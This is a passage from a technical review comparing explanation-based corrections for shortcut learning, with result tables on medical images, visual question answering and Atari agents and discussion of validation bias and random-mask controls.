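| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Average of the nine | 64.7% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 71.3% | 68.8% |
| Average worst-group accuracy | 22.3% | 63.4% | 60.5% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 35.8% |

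The three methods based on explanations generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and CFKD came first on six of the nine versions. The ranking is less clear on worst-group accuracy, where projection loses its lead over Group DRO and CFKD's lead over the direction penalty shrinks from 5.1 points to 2.9. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

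This comparison isn't an independent test of CFKD, the winning method, because Bender devised it and both researchers had published on it. CFKD also had an advantage because its teacher, a network standing in for a human expert, was trained on balanced data that the other methods weren't given.

The simpler methods were at a disadvantage. DFR works best with fresh images, but here it reused training images. The network already classified most of these perfectly, so there was little left to learn. The researchers also corrected only one network per version, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary with a different starting network. None of the five methods penalises relevance outside a mask, so the results are only indirect evidence about doing so.

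### Labels from clustering

All the methods except CFKD need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps. They got usable labels for only five of the nine versions, and had to outline the clusters by hand because automatic clustering almost never worked. On one Camelyon17 version, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that happened to appear in a few of them. The table gives average group accuracy over the five versions with usable labels.

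| Method | True labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| Projection | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Direction penalty | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

SpRAy's labels were almost identical to the true ones on both versions of Squares, so comparing results from the two sets of labels gives a rough idea of how much chance affects accuracy. Switching labels raised the direction penalty's accuracy on symmetric Squares from 79.6% to 86.8% and lowered projection's on asymmetric Squares from 85.2% to 76.2%. A difference of several points between methods on a single version is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

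### Choosing a model with biased validation data

Much of this instability came from choosing settings with so few validation images. Suppose a model is right about 40% of the images in a group where the cue misleads. It gets both of the group's validation images right with probability 0.4² = 0.16. If a search tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one looks perfect is

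1 − 0.84²⁰ ≈ 0.97

A longer search can thus make the choice worse. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, Delzer and Bender found that picking the direction-penalty model with the best validation score was little better than picking one at random. Group DRO and DFR had fewer settings to tune and were less affected by this problem.

Viviano and colleagues show that a model can score well in validation but poorly in the test when the validation data contain the same bias as the training data. In their main pneumonia experiment, the training data's link between disease and X-ray view was reversed in both the validation and test data, and ActDiff reached a test AUC of 0.68. When the validation data instead had the same link as the training data, ActDiff's AUC was 0.83 in validation and 0.33 in the test.

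The penalty strength was similar in both cases (1.6 and 1), so the difference may come mainly from when training stopped. But the uncorrected network's test AUC moved in the opposite direction, from 0.20 to 0.37, which is hard to explain.

They recommend taking validation data from a different environment, which researchers can do without knowing what the cue is. The final test should use a third environment, because a penalty tuned on one shift may work only for that shift. For an agent, researchers could tune the penalty on one set of altered games and report results on another.

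### Do better maps go with better generalisation?

If a correction works by moving relevance to the right place, models whose relevance maps are better placed should generalise better. Viviano and colleagues found this pattern in synthetic images but not in chest X-rays. Besides the pneumonia task, they trained networks to detect enlarged hearts in X-rays from two hospitals. In training, 90% of the ill patients came from one hospital, and in the test 90% came from the other. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-rays, which differed visibly between the hospitals.

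| Training | AUC when the hospital misleads | Overlap of map and mask | AUC with no link to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Background pixels shuffled | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the AUC, but their gains in AUC were no larger than the variation between training runs. Shuffling the background pixels during training gave the highest AUC but produced slightly worse maps than ordinary training.

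The last column gives results for networks trained and tested on data where disease had no link to the hospital. ActDiff did much worse there than ordinary training. This was a tuning problem, because a wider search that allowed a negligible penalty restored its AUC to 0.93. A wider search did not help in the equivalent pneumonia test, where ordinary training scored 0.76 and ActDiff about 0.6.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a doubtful way to diagnose poor generalisation, though they caution that they used small samples and large shifts. Their results show that checking where a saliency map highlights is a poor substitute for testing the model under shifted conditions. Several of the methods did reduce the damage from the misleading link, so the results don't show that guidance is useless.

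Later evidence is mixed. *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) reports that penalising differences between a model's saliency maps and human ones improved generalisation. Unguided models needed 2.4 times as much new data to match the guided models at detecting fake irises, and 6.1 times as much for chest X-rays. The guided models' maps were also more consistent between training runs. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) tested a variant that guides the difference between the maps for two classes. This variant outperformed ordinary saliency guidance in only one generalisation task, detecting synthetic faces, where AUC rose from 0.602 to 0.651.

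In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, Knights (2026) fine-tuned the attention weights of a vision transformer on records of where people looked. The model's attention moved closer to human gaze on all five measures used, and closer than that of a control model trained on gaze records from the wrong images. Yet its accuracy stayed the same on ordinary photographs, corrupted photographs and photographs from outside the training distribution. The same procedure made a convolutional network less accurate, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. The experiment did not target a known shortcut, so it can't show whether guiding attention would have removed one.

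### When the wrong masks work just as well

A relevance penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to the information in its masks. Suppose each mask marks every input as irrelevant at random, with probability p. In a model that is a weighted sum, the gradient for input i is its weight wᵢ, so the average penalty is

λ · Σ p · wᵢ² = λp · Σ wᵢ²

This is ordinary weight decay, which gives the ball and the opponent's paddle equal weights of 0.5 when their heights always match in training. An agent that at first followed only the paddle would therefore halve its reliance on the paddle, even though the masks contain no information about which input is spurious.

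Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a strong example in models that answer questions about images. These models often guess from the wording of the question. Such guesses fail on the VQA-CPv2 dataset because the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy by making answers more sensitive to image regions that people considered important. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with inverted importance scores, so that irrelevant regions scored highest, and with random scores. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

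| Importance scores | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| From people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human scores made no measurable difference to accuracy. They improved the maps somewhat, but the most influential region was still outside the three most relevant ones for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

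Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularisation. They argue that the penalty made the models fit the training data less closely, which weakened the link between question types and common answers. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. To test this, they replaced the guidance with a loss that pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this loss applied to just 1% of the data, accuracy reached 48.9%. On a version of the dataset where the common answers stayed the same, HINT and SCR with human scores lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

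The best control is to train with the same penalty but uninformative masks, for instance by giving each image the mask of another image. This keeps the size and typical shape of the masks. If the cue is always in the same place, swapped masks still cover it, so random or inverted masks are necessary. The penalty strength should be tuned separately for the control, because the best value may differ.

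Real guidance sometimes passes this test. When Hu and colleagues randomly placed the boxes in EASE, their attention penalty for models trained by reward, the models did worse than with reward alone. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports an intermediate result. Masks that copied each pixel's brightness improved image classifiers compared with no guidance, and masks that a second network had learned for the task improved them further. Brightness may contain some information about where objects are, so brightness masks are a weaker control than random masks.

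### How the agent studies measure up

The table shows whether tests of corrections for agents met two of the standards. The fourth column shows whether the test broke the link between the targeted cue and the right action, and the fifth shows whether the researchers also tested a shift that the correction was not designed for.

| Study | Correction | Test | Cue broken | Unrelated shift | Result |
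|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delfosse and colleagues | Delete the opponent's position | Pong, opponent hidden | Yes | No | Competent play |
| Langosco and colleagues | Move the coin in some training levels | CoinRun, coin moved | Yes | No | More agents went for the coin |
| Yang and colleagues | Reward only necessary tool use | Tagged maths questions | Yes | No | Needless searches near zero |
| Xing and colleagues | Film a third object from both cameras | Cameras swapped | Yes | No | Success rose from 20% to 75% |
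| Gerigk and colleagues | Task scrubbing | Cameras swapped | Yes | No | π0 rose from 0% to 48% |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Gaze penalty | Previous action displayed | Yes | New driving routes | Display cost 22%, not 30% |
| Ji and colleagues | Attention penalty | Ordinary Atari games | No | No | Higher scores in five of six games |
| Bertoin and colleagues | Penalty from the agent's own map | New scenery | No planted cue | No | Return of 747, not 126 |
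| *CGGT* | Learned object mask | New scenery | No planted cue | No | Return of 203, rival 109 |
| Derstroff and colleagues | Relative object positions | Picture shifted | Yes | Altered games | Lost 4% in altered games, not 30% |

Most of the methods that clearly succeeded changed the agent's data, input or reward. Of the penalty methods, only the one based on gaze was tested against a planted cue. Two of the studies tested agents in new scenery, which was a real shift, but of the kind their methods were built to handle.

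Derstroff and colleagues ran the broadest tests in the table. They trained five agents of each type on 13 Atari games, all with the same training settings. Using relative positions instead of screen positions raised a transformer network's normalised score in ordinary games from 0.54 to 1.10, where 1 is human level. A simpler network's score rose from 0.62 to 0.77.

They then shifted the whole picture by a random amount. The agents that used relative positions were almost unaffected, as expected, because their inputs did not change. Transformers that used screen positions lost 50% of their performance, and agents that played from pixels lost 88%. The altered games are a more informative test, because using relative positions does not guarantee success in them. The table shows scores before and after some of the alterations.

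| Game and change | Relative positions | Screen positions | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent hidden | 13 → 14 | 18 → −20 | 17 → 17 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
| Breakout: gravity added | 330 → 277 | 323 → 273 | 205 → 185 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different level | 2,449 → 214 | 217 → 413 | 3,907 → 466 |

The pixel agents kept winning at Pong when the opponent was invisible, whereas those of Delfosse and colleagues fell to the level of random play. Agents of the same general type don't always learn this shortcut, so anyone testing a correction should first confirm that their uncorrected agents have learned it. Pixel agents also lost only 7% of their performance across the altered games, so using relative positions is mainly an improvement over using screen positions.

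The overall loss of 4% also gives little weight to a failure in the new Ms. Pac-Man level, where the agents with relative positions kept only about 9% of their score. The 4% is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest.

The improvement also depends on the reference object. In a game of catch that Derstroff and colleagues built, transformers caught the target 22.4 times in 500 steps when positions were relative to the player, and 1.8 times when positions were absolute. When positions were relative to a fixed landmark, the transformers caught it only 1.4 times, even though shifting the whole scene doesn't change those positions either.
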